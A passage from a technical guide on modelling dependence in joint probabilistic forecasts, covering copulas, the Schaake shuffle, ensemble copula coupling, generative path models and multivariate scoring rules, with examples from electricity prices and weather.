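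The forecaster should also check the pattern over longer gaps. If $r$ is 0.8, errors five hours apart should have a correlation of $0.8^5$, or about 0.33. If the correlation in past errors is 0.6 instead, some common cause affects the whole day, and the decay pattern will understate the risk in the daily total.

**Common factors.** A factor model represents such a cause directly. With one factor, the normal score for hour $i$ is $v_if+\sqrt{1-v_i^2}\,\epsilon_i$, where $f$ is a shock common to all hours, such as an error in the wind forecast, and $\epsilon_i$ affects that hour alone. The correlation between two hours is the product of their loadings $v_i$, so loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give correlations of 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Salinas, Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues (2019) use this approach for taxi traffic at 1,214 places in New York in *High-Dimensional Multivariate Forecasting with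 Low-Rank Gaussian Copula Processes*. Their model has ten factors, so it needs about 12,000 loadings instead of 736,000 correlations, and a neural network updates the loadings from hour to hour.

**Series and periods together.** A joint forecast for five wind farms over 24 hours covers 120 outcomes, with 7,140 correlations between them. The Kronecker product builds these from one correlation matrix for the farms and another for the hours. For example, if two farms have a correlation of 0.5 in the same hour, and each farm has a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring hours, the correlation between one farm in hour 10 and the other in hour 11 is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the correlation between hours decays at a single rate as they get further apart, the whole matrix needs only 11 parameters, 10 for the pairs of farms and one for the decay rate.

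The product can't represent a weather front that reaches the second farm an hour after the first. The correlation across farms would then be highest one hour apart, but the product always makes it highest within the same hour.

Choi and colleagues tested this structure on 14 forecasting tasks, using the same marginals throughout. Compared with independent scenarios, the decay pattern improved a score for dependence over time by 22%, and the matrix between series improved the corresponding score for dependence across series by 5%. Fixing $r$ at a high value achieved much of the 22% improvement, and estimating it had no clear benefit. The detailed structure mattered more across series, where the estimated matrix beat a single common correlation on 12 of the 14 tasks.

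Adding detail also makes the dependence harder to estimate. In their battery study, Hirsch and Ziel try a separate correlation matrix for each weekday, which means estimating 1,932 correlations, each from a seventh of the data. In the intraday market, they find that letting the dependence change during the trading session adds little. A sensible default for a day's prices is to shrink the full matrix towards a decay pattern, and to shrink it less as data accumulate.

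### Faults and how they show

The forecaster can detect several of the faults below by simulating the total for each of many past days and calculating the share of days on which the actual total fell inside the simulated 90% interval. If the marginals are sound, the model overstates positive dependence when that share is well above 90% and understates it when the share is well below.

Baron and colleagues estimate $r$ from the raw series instead of from forecast errors, and Choi and colleagues also estimate dependence from past outcomes. This is convenient when no record of past forecasts exists, but it can overstate the correlation between errors, especially at short horizons. Suppose each value of a series is 0.9 times the previous one plus a new shock. Neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9, but the errors one and two steps ahead have a correlation of only 0.67. For errors ten and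 eleven steps ahead, the correlation is 0.89. When the correlation is overstated, the scenarios look too smooth and totals fall inside their intervals too often.

**In-sample residuals** are errors on the data used to fit the model, and their correlation can have the opposite sign to that of future errors. When the stockholder estimates mean demand from ten observations, the residuals must add up to zero, so any two have a correlation of −1/9, while any two future errors have a correlation of +1/11.

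One-step residuals are also misleading, because the model uses the actual value from the previous hour to predict the next. For a random walk, these residuals are independent even though the errors one and two steps ahead are correlated. *Cross-temporal probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2023) finds that one-step residuals bias the covariance matrix and make some correlations zero by definition.

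Both mistakes tend to make totals fall outside their intervals too often. The remedy is to refit the model regularly using only earlier data, and to record its errors over the full horizon. This can take a lot of computing. Zhang and colleagues estimate the matrix from training data instead, as do Hirsch and Ziel in the battery study.

A constant bias in the marginals, or a normal marginal that is always too narrow by the same factor, leaves the estimated correlation unchanged. Errors in the marginals that vary over time can change it. If the true correlation between two hours is 0.3 and the forecasts for both hours are half a standard deviation too low in one month and too high by the same amount in the next, the correlation estimated over both months is 0.44. The forecast errors really are more correlated while this pattern of bias continues, so a forecaster who corrects the marginals must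 also re-estimate the correlation matrix.

When the marginal distributions have thin tails, a single extreme day can dominate the correlation estimate. Suppose the forecast errors for two hourly prices are uncorrelated except on one day out of 90, when both prices land six standard deviations above their forecasts. That day raises the estimated correlation from zero to 0.29.

A histogram of the probability levels will show these problems. It should be flat, and peaks at 0 and 1 mean that the marginals are too narrow. To make the correlation estimate more robust, the forecaster can replace each level with its rank divided by $T+1$. The highest score in 90 days is then 2.29, and no score is infinite. Grothe and colleagues estimate their Gaussian copula from rank correlations. But using ranks corrects only the correlation matrix, and step 6 still passes the scenarios through the faulty marginals.

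**A matrix that is not positive definite.** This usually appears as an error message when the software computes the Cholesky factor. It can happen when a forecaster estimates each pair from different days, as with missing data or trading sessions of different lengths, or sets some correlations by hand. Suppose hours 17 and 18 have an estimated correlation of 0.9, as do hours 18 and 19, but hours 17 and 19 have one of only 0.2. Adding the scores for hours 17 and 19 and subtracting the score for hour 18 would give a variance of

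$$3+2(0.2-0.9-0.9)=-0.2,$$

which is impossible. Choi and colleagues repair such a matrix by raising its negative eigenvalues to a tiny positive number and rescaling the diagonal to 1. This changes the three correlations to 0.78, 0.78 and 0.23. Shrinking them all by 16% also works, and gives 0.76, 0.76 and 0.17. When a repair moves the numbers this far, the forecaster should look for a mistake in the data first.

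Using too few scenarios makes the estimate of CVaR, the average over the worst 5% of scenarios, unreliable. With 100 scenarios, that average uses only five of them. For the trade that buys at 50 euros and sells at 80, the true CVaR is about 4 euros, but the estimate has a standard error of 3 euros. A trader who requires a positive CVaR would wrongly reject the trade in a little under one run in ten. With 1,000 scenarios, the standard error falls to 1 euro. The simplest test is to draw a new set of scenarios and solve the problem again. If the plan changes noticeably, the optimiser needs more scenarios.

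A Gaussian copula can misrepresent the dependence between forecast errors even when it is otherwise built correctly, because it lacks tail dependence in the limit. In a stress test in *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (2026), a Gaussian copula with the true correlation matrix led to higher costs than assuming independence.

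## Alternatives to the Gaussian copula, and when extra flexibility helps

Instead of using a Gaussian copula, a forecaster can take the dependence directly from past errors without fitting a formula, fit a more flexible copula, or train a neural network to generate whole scenarios. All three can represent patterns that a correlation matrix cannot, but they usually need more data.

### Reusing whole past days

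The simplest method is to resample past errors a day at a time. The forecaster picks a past day at random and adds each hour's error from that day to tomorrow's point forecast for the same hour. Each scenario therefore contains a combination of errors that occurred on a single day.

Resampling gives tomorrow the same spread as the past, even when tomorrow looks unusually uncertain. The *Schaake shuffle*, named after a hydrologist at the US National Weather Service, keeps only the order of the past errors and takes everything else from tomorrow's marginal forecasts:

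1. Take $m$ past days and rank their errors separately for each hour, from 1 (lowest) to $m$.
2. For each hour of tomorrow, take $m$ quantiles of the marginal forecast, at the levels $1/(m+1), \dots, m/(m+1)$.
3. Build one scenario from each past day by giving every hour the quantile with the same rank as that day's error.

The table shows both methods applied to hours 17, 18 and 19, using five past days and the marginal forecasts from the earlier Gaussian copula example.

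| Past day | Errors | Scenario from resampling | Ranks of the errors | Scenario from the shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4, 2, −20 | 76, 102, 108 | 2, 3, 1 | 75.7, 100.0, 102.4 |
| 2 | 12, 20, 15 | 92, 120, 143 | 5, 5, 4 | 89.7, 114.5, 131.8 |
| 3 | 1, −3, 8 | 81, 97, 136 | 3, 2, 3 | 80.0, 93.5, 120.0 |
| 4 | −10, −14, −5 | 70, 86, 123 | 1, 1, 2 | 70.3, 85.5, 110.9 |
| 5 | 6, 11, 31 | 86, 111, 159 | 4, 4, 5 | 84.3, 106.5, 151.5 |

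On day 5 the error in hour 19 was the largest of the five, so the last scenario gets the highest of the five quantiles for that hour, 151.5 euros. If tomorrow's forecast for hour 19 were twice as wide, the shuffled prices would spread out accordingly, while the resampled ones would not change.

Weather forecasters usually rank past observations instead of past errors, as *Comparison of multivariate post-processing methods using global ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (2022) describes. This can add dependence that the forecast already explains. A variant in *A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle* (2015) takes the ranks only from dates when the forecast resembled the current one. Grothe and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking errors.

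With either method, the number of past days limits the variety of the scenarios. A window of 90 days gives only 90 scenarios, too few for a reliable CVaR, and drawing the same days repeatedly adds no new patterns. When Choi and colleagues drew ten paths this way, they were 1.5% worse than independent paths on the energy score, which measures how far a set of scenarios lies from the outcome, probably because several of the ten were copies. With 100 paths, the shuffle was 1.3% better than independence.

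### Results for electricity prices

Grothe and colleagues tested the shuffle on two years of day-ahead prices in each of five markets. They also tested a Gaussian copula, but with normal marginals. The table compares each version with independent scenarios from the same marginals.

| Market | Energy score with the shuffle | Same marginals, independent hours | Reduction from the shuffle | Reduction from the Gaussian copula |
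|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 19.84 | 20.40 | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Pennsylvania–New Jersey–Maryland | 14.59 | 15.13 | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| Belgium | 35.13 | 36.42 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| France | 22.55 | 23.09 | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| Nordic countries | 9.73 | 10.18 | 4.4% | 2.1% |

A small percentage change in the energy score can accompany a large change in the distribution of a total. For example, the same forecasts that produced the German row raised the coverage of the daily load price from 55% to 93%.

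The shuffle reduced the score more than the Gaussian copula did in every market, but the Gaussian form may not be the reason. The Gaussian copula was tested only with normal marginals, which were less well calibrated than those used with the shuffle. Changing only the marginals, with hours treated as independent, accounts for 68% to 83% of the difference between the two full versions.

A test on German electricity demand also shows how much the marginals matter. Errors in the published demand forecast follow a weekly pattern, and modelling that pattern before applying the shuffle cut the energy score by 56%, from 13,413 to 5,855. With the pattern modelled, the shuffle was only 3.7% better than assuming independence.

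In the German intraday market, traders can buy and sell power for all the hours of a day at the same time, until shortly before delivery. Hirsch and Ziel simulated these prices in 15-minute steps, starting from the day-ahead price, and tested the simulations on data from 2022, the year of the European energy crisis. One group of methods reused past price paths, and the other drew price changes from fitted distributions.

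| Source of the price changes | Dependence between delivery hours | Energy score, whole session | Energy score, last three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past paths | Each hour from its own random day | 813 | 191 |
| Past paths | All hours from the same day | 802 | 186 |
| Fitted distributions | Independent | 1,028 | 258 |
| Fitted distributions | Gaussian, constant | 992 | 243 |
| Fitted distributions | Gaussian, varying over the session | 1,023 | 257 |

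Adding constant Gaussian dependence improved the score for the whole session by 3.5%. Letting the correlations vary during the session lost most of that gain. The more flexible model has to estimate how each of the 276 correlations changes with time, and the extra estimation error may outweigh the benefit of capturing any real variation.

Resampling whole days did best, though mainly because of its marginals, since drawing each hour separately did almost as well. Resampling also cannot produce a price change larger than any in the sample. This kept the simulations stable in a turbulent year, but it would be a drawback for a trader who needs to prepare for an unprecedented spike.

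The exact gains are uncertain because the average score for the marginal forecasts also changed. A copula should leave the marginals unchanged, but for the fitted distributions this score was 17% worse with constant dependence than with independence. The energy scores favour constant dependence, but the comparison did not hold the marginals fixed.

### Ensemble copula coupling

Past errors show the usual dependence, but the dependence tomorrow may be different. Weather centres get information about the specific day by running their forecasting model many times with slightly different starting conditions. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, for example, makes 50 runs, which together form an *ensemble*.

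*Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting, 2013) sets out a way to use the dependence in a weather ensemble, here one with 50 runs. The forecaster first corrects the marginal forecast for each place, time and weather variable, since raw ensembles are often biased or too narrow. The forecaster then takes 50 values from each corrected marginal and arranges them in the rank order of the original runs. If run 7 has the second-highest wind speed at one farm and the highest at another, scenario 7 gets the second-highest corrected value at the first farm and the highest at the second. The 50 values can be evenly spaced quantiles, random draws or transformed versions of the original runs.

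The ranks reflect what is uncertain about that day. If the storm passes at different times in different runs, runs with high wind in the early hours tend to have low wind later, even if the errors in those hours are usually positively correlated. The reordering also takes almost no computation. This matters in weather forecasting, where Schefzik and colleagues count 900 million outcomes for five variables on a fine grid over 72 forecast times.

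The method needs a trustworthy ensemble. A forecaster with a weather ensemble can use it for electricity prices by putting each run through a price model, but the differences between the runs will then leave out price errors with other causes, such as power plant failures. The method also cannot produce more scenarios than the ensemble has runs, whereas the Schaake shuffle can produce one for each suitable day in the archive.

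Neither method is always better. *Multivariate discrete copulas, with applications in probabilistic weather forecasting* (2015) reports that the Schaake shuffle performed better in many settings of an early comparison, but that comparison used an ensemble of only 11 runs. According to *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2022), later comparisons often found the two methods about equally good.

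A forecaster can also search for a better rank order. In *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, Lakatos (2026) starts with the ranks from 50 past observations, picks a weather station and two scenarios at random, and swaps the scenarios' ranks at that station. Lakatos keeps the swap if it improves the scores on past forecasts. After many trials, the final order serves as a template for future days.

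On German wind and temperature forecasts, this method beat the strongest competitor by 1% to 2% on the energy score and by 5% to 8% on the variogram score, which compares predicted and actual differences between pairs of outcomes. The competitors included a Gaussian copula, ensemble copula coupling and several versions of the Schaake shuffle. But Lakatos optimised the template for the same two scores, so the gains may be smaller for a user who cares about something else.

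### Tail dependence and the t copula

Under a Gaussian copula, extreme values become nearly independent the further one goes into the tail. *Tail dependence* measures this for a pair of outcomes. If $U_1$ and $U_2$ are their probability levels, the upper tail dependence is

$$\lambda=\lim_{q\to 1}P(U_2>q\mid U_1>q),$$

the chance that the second outcome is extreme when the first is, as "extreme" comes to mean ever rarer values. Lower tail dependence is the same limit for low values. For a Gaussian copula both are zero at any correlation below 1.

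The *Student-t copula* has positive tail dependence. To draw from it, the forecaster starts with correlated normal draws, as for the Gaussian copula, and divides all the draws in a scenario by the same random number $\sqrt{w/\nu}$, where $w$ has a chi-squared distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom. When this number happens to be small, all the draws in the scenario become large together. The forecaster then uses the Student-t distribution function to turn the draws into probability levels, and the marginal forecasts to turn those into prices. For a correlation $\rho$, the tail dependence is

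$$\lambda=2\,t_{\nu+1}\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{(\nu+1)(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}}\right),$$

with $t_{\nu+1}$ the distribution function with $\nu+1$ degrees of freedom. As $\nu$ grows, the t copula approaches the Gaussian one. The table gives the chance that the price in hour 18 is extreme when the price in hour 17 is, with a correlation of 0.8 for both copulas and $\nu=4$.

| Meaning of "extreme" | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula |
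|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 5% | 5% | 50% | 57% |
| Highest 1% | 1% | 38% | 52% |
| Highest 0.1% | 0.1% | 26% | 50% |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 49% |

The choice of copula matters most to someone who must survive rare events. For a factory that buys power in both hours, the difference between the Gaussian and t copulas is modest at the 5% level. But both prices land in their highest 0.1% about once in ten years under the Gaussian and once in five and a half years under the t.

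Those are also the events with the least data. For one pair of hours, the Gaussian copula predicts 1.4 days a year when both prices are in their highest 1%, and the t copula predicts 1.9, so a year of data from one pair cannot show which copula is right. Using all 276 pairs helps less than it seems to, because a single bad day affects many of them.

The t copula also imposes tail dependence on outcomes that may not have any. With $\nu=4$ and a correlation of zero, when one price is in its highest 1%, the other has a 9.5% chance of being in its own highest 1%, compared with 1% under independence. A forecaster who models electricity prices and an unrelated quantity with one t copula would therefore overstate how often both are extreme together.

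The shared random number acts like a common level of volatility for the day. If the forecaster can predict that volatility, for example because a storm is coming, the marginal forecasts should reflect it. Once those forecasts widen on volatile days, the model of the remaining errors may need less tail dependence or none.

### Vine copulas

A t copula applies the same $\nu$ to every pair and treats high and low extremes alike. A *vine copula* allows each pair its own type of dependence. For hours 17, 18 and 19, the forecaster chooses one copula for hours 17 and 18, another for hours 18 and 19, and a third for what still links hours 17 and 19 once the price in hour 18 is known. The joint density of the three probability levels is the product of three pair densities:

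$$c(u_1,u_2,u_3)=c_{12}(u_1,u_2)\;c_{23}(u_2,u_3)\;c_{13|2}(u_{1|2},u_{3|2}),$$

where $u_{1|2}$ is the probability level of hour 17 given the price in hour 18, and $u_{3|2}$ is the same for hour 19. (In the usual simplified version, the third copula does not itself change with the price in hour 18.) To simulate a day, the forecaster draws hour 17 first, then hour 18 given hour 17, then hour 19 given both.

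This arrangement in time order is called a *D-vine*. It can represent prices that spike together but do not crash together. For 24 hours it needs 276 pair copulas, each with a family to choose and at least one parameter to estimate. A forecaster can reduce this number by modelling only the dependence between hours that are close together and treating the remaining pairs as conditionally independent.

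In some cases, such as the earlier Gaussian example, nothing is lost. The correlation of 0.36 between hours 17 and 19 equals 0.6 × 0.6, so these two hours are independent once hour 18 is known. A day with this decay pattern needs only the 23 copulas for neighbouring hours.

### Adding dependence to pretrained models

A user whose pretrained model outputs only quantiles can still get whole paths by sampling one step at a time. The user draws a value for the first step, adds it to the history, runs the model again to forecast the second step, and repeats this until the path is complete. Ten paths over 14 days take 140 model runs. Baron and colleagues need only one run, because they get all the marginals from it and join them with a Gaussian copula whose single parameter is the correlation between neighbouring values in the series.

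They compared the copula with step-by-step sampling on several collections of business and economic series, using three pretrained models and ten paths per series. On 4,227 daily series, the copula was 3.7 times as fast with Chronos-Bolt, 72 times as fast with TiRex and 100 times as fast with TimesFM. Its variogram score was generally as good or better.

The marginal forecasts often improved as well, particularly at longer horizons. In step-by-step sampling, an early error becomes part of the history for every later step, so a path can drift away from a plausible trend. The copula method avoids this, but the comparison therefore reflects both better marginals and a different dependence structure.

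Choi and colleagues avoided this mixing by keeping the marginals fixed. The table shows the average improvement over independent paths across their 14 tasks and three models, with 100 paths per forecast.

| Dependence added | Energy score | Variogram score over time | Variogram score between series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over time, one parameter | 2.65% | 21.64% | 0.00% |
| Between series | 0.02% | −0.02% | 4.71% |
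| Both | 2.52% | 21.61% | 4.69% |
| Schaake shuffle | 1.79% | 20.06% | 3.92% |

Modelling dependence over time improved the score on all 14 tasks. Modelling dependence between series improved it on 11 and made it worse on three. Past links between series can weaken or change, and a forecaster who assumes they will last may do worse than one who ignores them.

A fixed correlation between neighbouring steps can replace the estimated one only if its value is roughly right. Fixing it at 0.9 improved the score for dependence over time by 20%, compared with 7% at 0.5 and 15% at 0.99.

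The shuffle did slightly worse than the Gaussian copula here, although it did better for day-ahead prices. Short histories may be part of the reason. One group of tasks had 73 weekly observations and a horizon of eight weeks, which gives the shuffle only nine separate blocks of history to rank, while a one-parameter copula can be fitted to every pair of neighbouring weeks.

The scores reported by Baron and colleagues and by Choi and colleagues show that the paths became more realistic, but neither group measured whether anyone would have chosen a different plan or earned more as a result.

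Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PathFM*, tested whether a richer copula would do better. They combined six scores, including scores for the total, the maximum and the first crossing of a threshold, into one measure on which zero matches a simple seasonal forecast and higher is better. For the pretrained model TimesFM-3 on 94 tasks, with the better of two treatments of the tails in each case, the results were:

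| Dependence between steps | Combined score |
|---|---|
| All steps in perfect step | 0.474 |
| Independent | 0.492 |
| Ranks from blocks of past data | 0.526 |
| D-vine | 0.536 |
| Gaussian copula with one parameter | 0.545 |

The D-vine recovered most of the gain over independence, but the one-parameter copula scored higher. Assuming perfect dependence was worse than assuming independence.

When Yao and colleagues estimated the parameter from residuals instead of the raw series, the score fell to 0.530, which seems to go against the advice to estimate dependence from errors. The correlation between errors and the correlation between the raw series are nearly equal at long horizons, but they can differ widely in a day-ahead price forecast.

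### Models that generate whole paths

A *generative model* produces complete scenarios directly, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose a copula. PathFM, Yao and colleagues' model, uses *flow matching*. In training, the network receives a point on the straight line between a path of random noise and a real future path, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the real path. To forecast, the user starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions until the noise becomes a path. Each new draw of noise gives another scenario that already includes the dependence over time and between series.

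Following the directions normally takes many small steps. Yao and colleagues trained a second version that needs only one or two, so the smaller model produces 32 paths in about 52 milliseconds on a single graphics card, compared with 23 milliseconds for Chronos-2 with independent paths.

On the combined score, the larger PathFM model reached 0.5458 and TimesFM-3 with the one-parameter copula reached 0.5446, a difference that could easily be due to chance. TimesFM-3 also had better marginals, so a user who already has good marginal forecasts loses little by adding a simple copula instead of switching models.

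PathFM had learned some dependence between steps that the one-parameter copula misses, though. Yao and colleagues kept all of PathFM's simulated values for each step and changed only how they combined them into paths. The score was 0.467 with independent steps, 0.532 with the one-parameter copula and 0.552 with PathFM's own pairing, so the copula captured about three-quarters of the gain that PathFM's pairing achieved over independent steps. The copula cut the underlying losses by 12%, and PathFM's pairing cut the remainder by another 4%.

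The learned dependence should help most when there is little history for estimating a correlation. With only 64 past observations, PathFM scored 0.434 and TimesFM-3 with the copula scored 0.403. With 8,192 observations, the difference was no longer statistically significant. PathFM is still somewhat overconfident, as its 90% intervals contained the outcome 86.5% of the time.

Generative models could also be useful for joint extremes, where a Gaussian copula is weakest. *Probabilistic Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Diffusion Copulas* reports that models trained on marginals and dependence together tend to underestimate the risk of extreme losses. For cryptocurrency returns, it instead fits heavy-tailed marginals first, then trains a generative model on the dependence alone. The resulting forecasts assigned a realistic probability to simultaneous crashes, while the competing models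 assigned them almost none.

A firm that trains such a model on its own data needs a long record. Lakatos notes that generative models for weather forecasts usually need more data and computing than reordering methods, and involve more choices about the network and its training. These demands are hard to meet with a year of daily errors from one market, so a pretrained model or a simple copula is more practical.

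## Scoring a joint forecast

A forecaster can use past outcomes to check whether modelling the dependence made a joint forecast more accurate. A *score* is a number calculated from a forecast and the outcome that followed, and the forecaster averages it over many days. Lower is better for every score below.

The usual score for a marginal forecast is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS),

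$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast $F$. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome $y$. The second gives credit for the forecast's own spread. Without it, the best forecast would be a single point at the median.

Averaging the CRPS over 24 hours cannot reveal whether a forecast has the wrong dependence between hours, because each hour's score uses only that hour's marginal forecast. Two joint forecasts with the same marginals get the same score every day, whatever the actual prices are, so more data would not help tell them apart.

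A score is *proper* if no forecast has a lower expected score than the true distribution, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a higher one. With an improper score, a forecaster could do better by reporting something other than their real beliefs. The average CRPS is proper for a joint forecast but not strictly proper, because a forecast with the right marginals and the wrong copula gets the same expected score as the true distribution.

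### Five ways to score dependence

The **energy score** extends the CRPS to several outcomes by using the straight-line distance between whole paths:

$$\mathrm{ES}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert.$$

The energy score rewards scenarios that lie close to the outcome and have the right spread. It is strictly proper for any distribution with a finite mean, and it can be computed from scenarios alone. Variables with large errors dominate the score, so a forecaster who combines prices in euros with demand in megawatts should rescale them first.

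Many programs estimate the second term from $m$ scenarios by averaging over all $m^2$ pairs, including each scenario paired with itself. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) warns that this introduces a bias of order $1/m$, so the expected score depends on the number of scenarios. A forecast can then look worse merely because it has fewer scenarios. Averaging over only the $m(m-1)$ pairs of different scenarios removes the bias.

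The **variogram score** compares the differences between outcomes with the differences that the forecast led one to expect:

$$\mathrm{VS}_p(F,y)=\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\Big(|y_i-y_j|^p-\mathbb{E}|X_i-X_j|^p\Big)^2.$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ are often all 1, and $p$ is usually 0.5 or 1. The score is proper but not strictly proper. If every price forecast is 20 euros too high, the differences and the score don't change. Errors in spread and correlation can also cancel. If two errors have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, a normal forecast with standard deviations of 2 and a correlation of 0.95 gets the same variogram score as the true distribution, because it gives the difference the same distribution. This would be harmless for a trade between the two hours, but the forecast standard deviation of the sum would be more than double the true value.

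The **Dawid–Sebastiani score** uses only the forecast's mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\mathrm{DSS}(F,y)=\log\det\Sigma+(y-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu).$$

The first term penalises a forecast that is too wide, and the second penalises outcomes that the covariance matrix makes unlikely. The score is proper but not strictly proper, because it ignores everything beyond means and covariances, including tail dependence. A forecaster who estimates $\Sigma$ from scenarios needs more scenarios than variables, or the matrix has no inverse.

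The **log score** is $-\log f(y)$, where $f$ is the joint forecast density and $y$ is the observed outcome. It is strictly proper, and a higher density at $y$ gives a lower, better score. Many models that generate scenarios have no usable density, and a single outcome with zero forecast density makes the score infinite. For a normal forecast, the log score equals half the Dawid–Sebastiani score plus a constant.

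A **copula score** applies a joint score to the probability levels $u_i=F_i(y_i)$ instead of the outcomes. With the log score, this gives $-\log c(u_1,\dots,u_n)$, where $c$ is the copula density. Adding the marginal log scores gives the joint log score.

### A worked comparison

Suppose two errors are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. One forecaster models their joint distribution correctly, while the other has the same marginals but assumes the errors are independent. The table gives the expected scores. The last column shows roughly how many days of data would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference in scores with a one-sided test at the 5% level, if the days are independent and there are many scenarios.

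| Score | Correct forecast | Independent forecast | Increase | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, average of the two | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0% | No number is enough |
| Energy | 0.843 | 0.868 | 3% | 15 |
| Variogram, $p=0.5$ | 0.154 | 0.364 | 136% | 18 |
| Dawid–Sebastiani | 0.98 | 2.00 | 104% | 15 |
| Log | 2.33 | 2.84 | 22% | 15 |
| Copula log | −0.51 | 0 | Not meaningful | 15 |

The percentage increases are almost no guide to the number of days needed to tell the two forecasts apart. The Dawid–Sebastiani score and the log score contain the same information here, but the first rises by 104% and the second by 22%, only because the log score includes an added constant. The energy score rises by just 3%, but the difference between the two forecasts' energy scores also varies little from day to day when both are scored on the same outcomes.

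Weak correlation is much harder to detect. If the true correlation were 0.2, it would take about 600 days of data from this one pair to tell the two forecasts apart by log score.

The bias from using a small number of scenarios can also be large enough to make the correct forecast score worse than an incorrect one. With 30 scenarios and the $m^2$ formula, the correct forecast would have an expected energy score of 0.871, worse than the 0.868 of the independent forecast with unlimited scenarios.

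If the errors were independent and a forecaster assumed a correlation of 0.8, the Dawid–Sebastiani score would rise by 2.53, compared with 1.02 if the correlation were 0.8 and the forecaster assumed independence. The energy score would rise by 0.025 in both cases. A forecaster who selects models by the log score will therefore tend to avoid very strong correlations unless the data support them well.

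### Scoring the copula on its own

Fissler and Hoga (2024) prove in *How to Compare Copula Forecasts?* that, in general, no score can evaluate the copula separately from the marginals. Suppose that on half of all days two prices vary independently around 50 euros, and on the other half they vary independently around 100 euros. A valid copula score would have to rank independence first on both kinds of day, and therefore on average over all days. But over all days the two prices are strongly dependent, so independence is the wrong copula for the combined distribution.

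If the competing forecasts share the same correct marginals, any strictly proper joint score ranks their copulas properly. If the marginals are wrong, the probability levels are wrong too, and the true copula may not get the best score.

Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, propose multiplying the CRPS by an energy score for the copula. They prove that the product is strictly proper for continuous outcomes, but the proof uses probability levels from the true marginals, which nobody knows, so in practice they rank the forecast levels for each hour over the whole test period. In their simulations the product was usually less powerful than the plain energy score, so there is little reason to prefer it.

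### Is the energy score too insensitive?

Many forecasters distrust the energy score because of a 2013 working paper by Pinson and Tastu. They measured how much the score rises when a forecaster gets the mean, variance or correlation of two normally distributed outcomes wrong. Errors in correlation had little effect. Even forecasting no correlation when the true correlation was perfect raised the score by only 7%.

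Ziel and Berk repeated the experiment with 512 forecasts, each with 16,384 scenarios. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, the energy score rose by 5%, the variogram score by 25% and the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which suits normal data, by about 175%. They then tested whether chance could explain the average differences. When the true correlation was zero, the test statistic was about 4 or more at forecast correlations of 0.4 and above for the energy and Dawid–Sebastiani scores, but only at 0.6 and above for the variogram score.

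Another test case was a household that showers at exactly one of three hours, so its demand peaks once each morning. A normal forecast with the right means and covariances gets the same expected Dawid–Sebastiani score as the truth, although its scenarios may contain two peaks or none. Of these three scores, only the energy score could separate the truth from all seven wrong forecasts. Some of the harder comparisons needed more than 1,000 scenarios, and for the hardest, even 16,384 may have been too few.

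Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, are much more pessimistic. They used 30 forecast dates and made each error just large enough for the log score to detect it 80% of the time. The table shows how often other scores detected the same errors. For each number of outcomes, they took the best result across different numbers of scenarios, then averaged these best results.

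| Score | All correlations missing from the forecast | Correlations missing within separate pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Sebastiani | 51% | 38% |
| Energy, full formula | 25% | 11% |
| Variogram | 24% | 21% |
| CRPS | 8–9% | 8% |

The energy and variogram scores would have needed hundreds or thousands of forecast dates to match the log score.

The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Ziel and Berk's correlation tests had two outcomes and hundreds of forecasts, whereas Marcotte and colleagues included tests with many outcomes but only 30 forecasts. With many outcomes, a very small correlation in every pair is enough to make a detectable difference in the log score. That correlation mainly changes the variance of the total, while the energy score averages distances in every direction, which probably dilutes the effect.

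Large errors are easier to detect. Marcotte and colleagues also took a model of 9,864 outcomes, fitted to solar power data, as the truth and tested a forecast with all the correlations removed. The energy and variogram scores detected the error every time, even with 30 dates and 100 scenarios. When they instead added a small constant to every forecast, the energy score detected the error only 19% of the time and the variogram score 5%, compared with 100% for the CRPS. A joint score should therefore never replace the marginal scores.

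Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, favour the variogram score with $p=0.5$. They fitted eight models to exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices, let each in turn generate the outcomes, and counted how often a wrong model scored better than the true one on a single draw. When a model with changing correlations generated the outcomes, a wrong model scored better in 31–32% of cases under the variogram score with $p=0.5$, 39–42% under the energy score and the variogram score with $p=1$, and 50–54% under the variogram score with $p=2$. However, the models differed mainly in their marginals, so the experiment is weak evidence about dependence.

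The results for $p=2$ are evidence against judging a score by the percentage gap it puts between other models and the true one. Averaged over all the models, scores with $p=2$ were 78 times the true model's, compared with 1.23 times for the energy score. Yet $p=2$ made the most mistakes, because a few enormous values drove its average.

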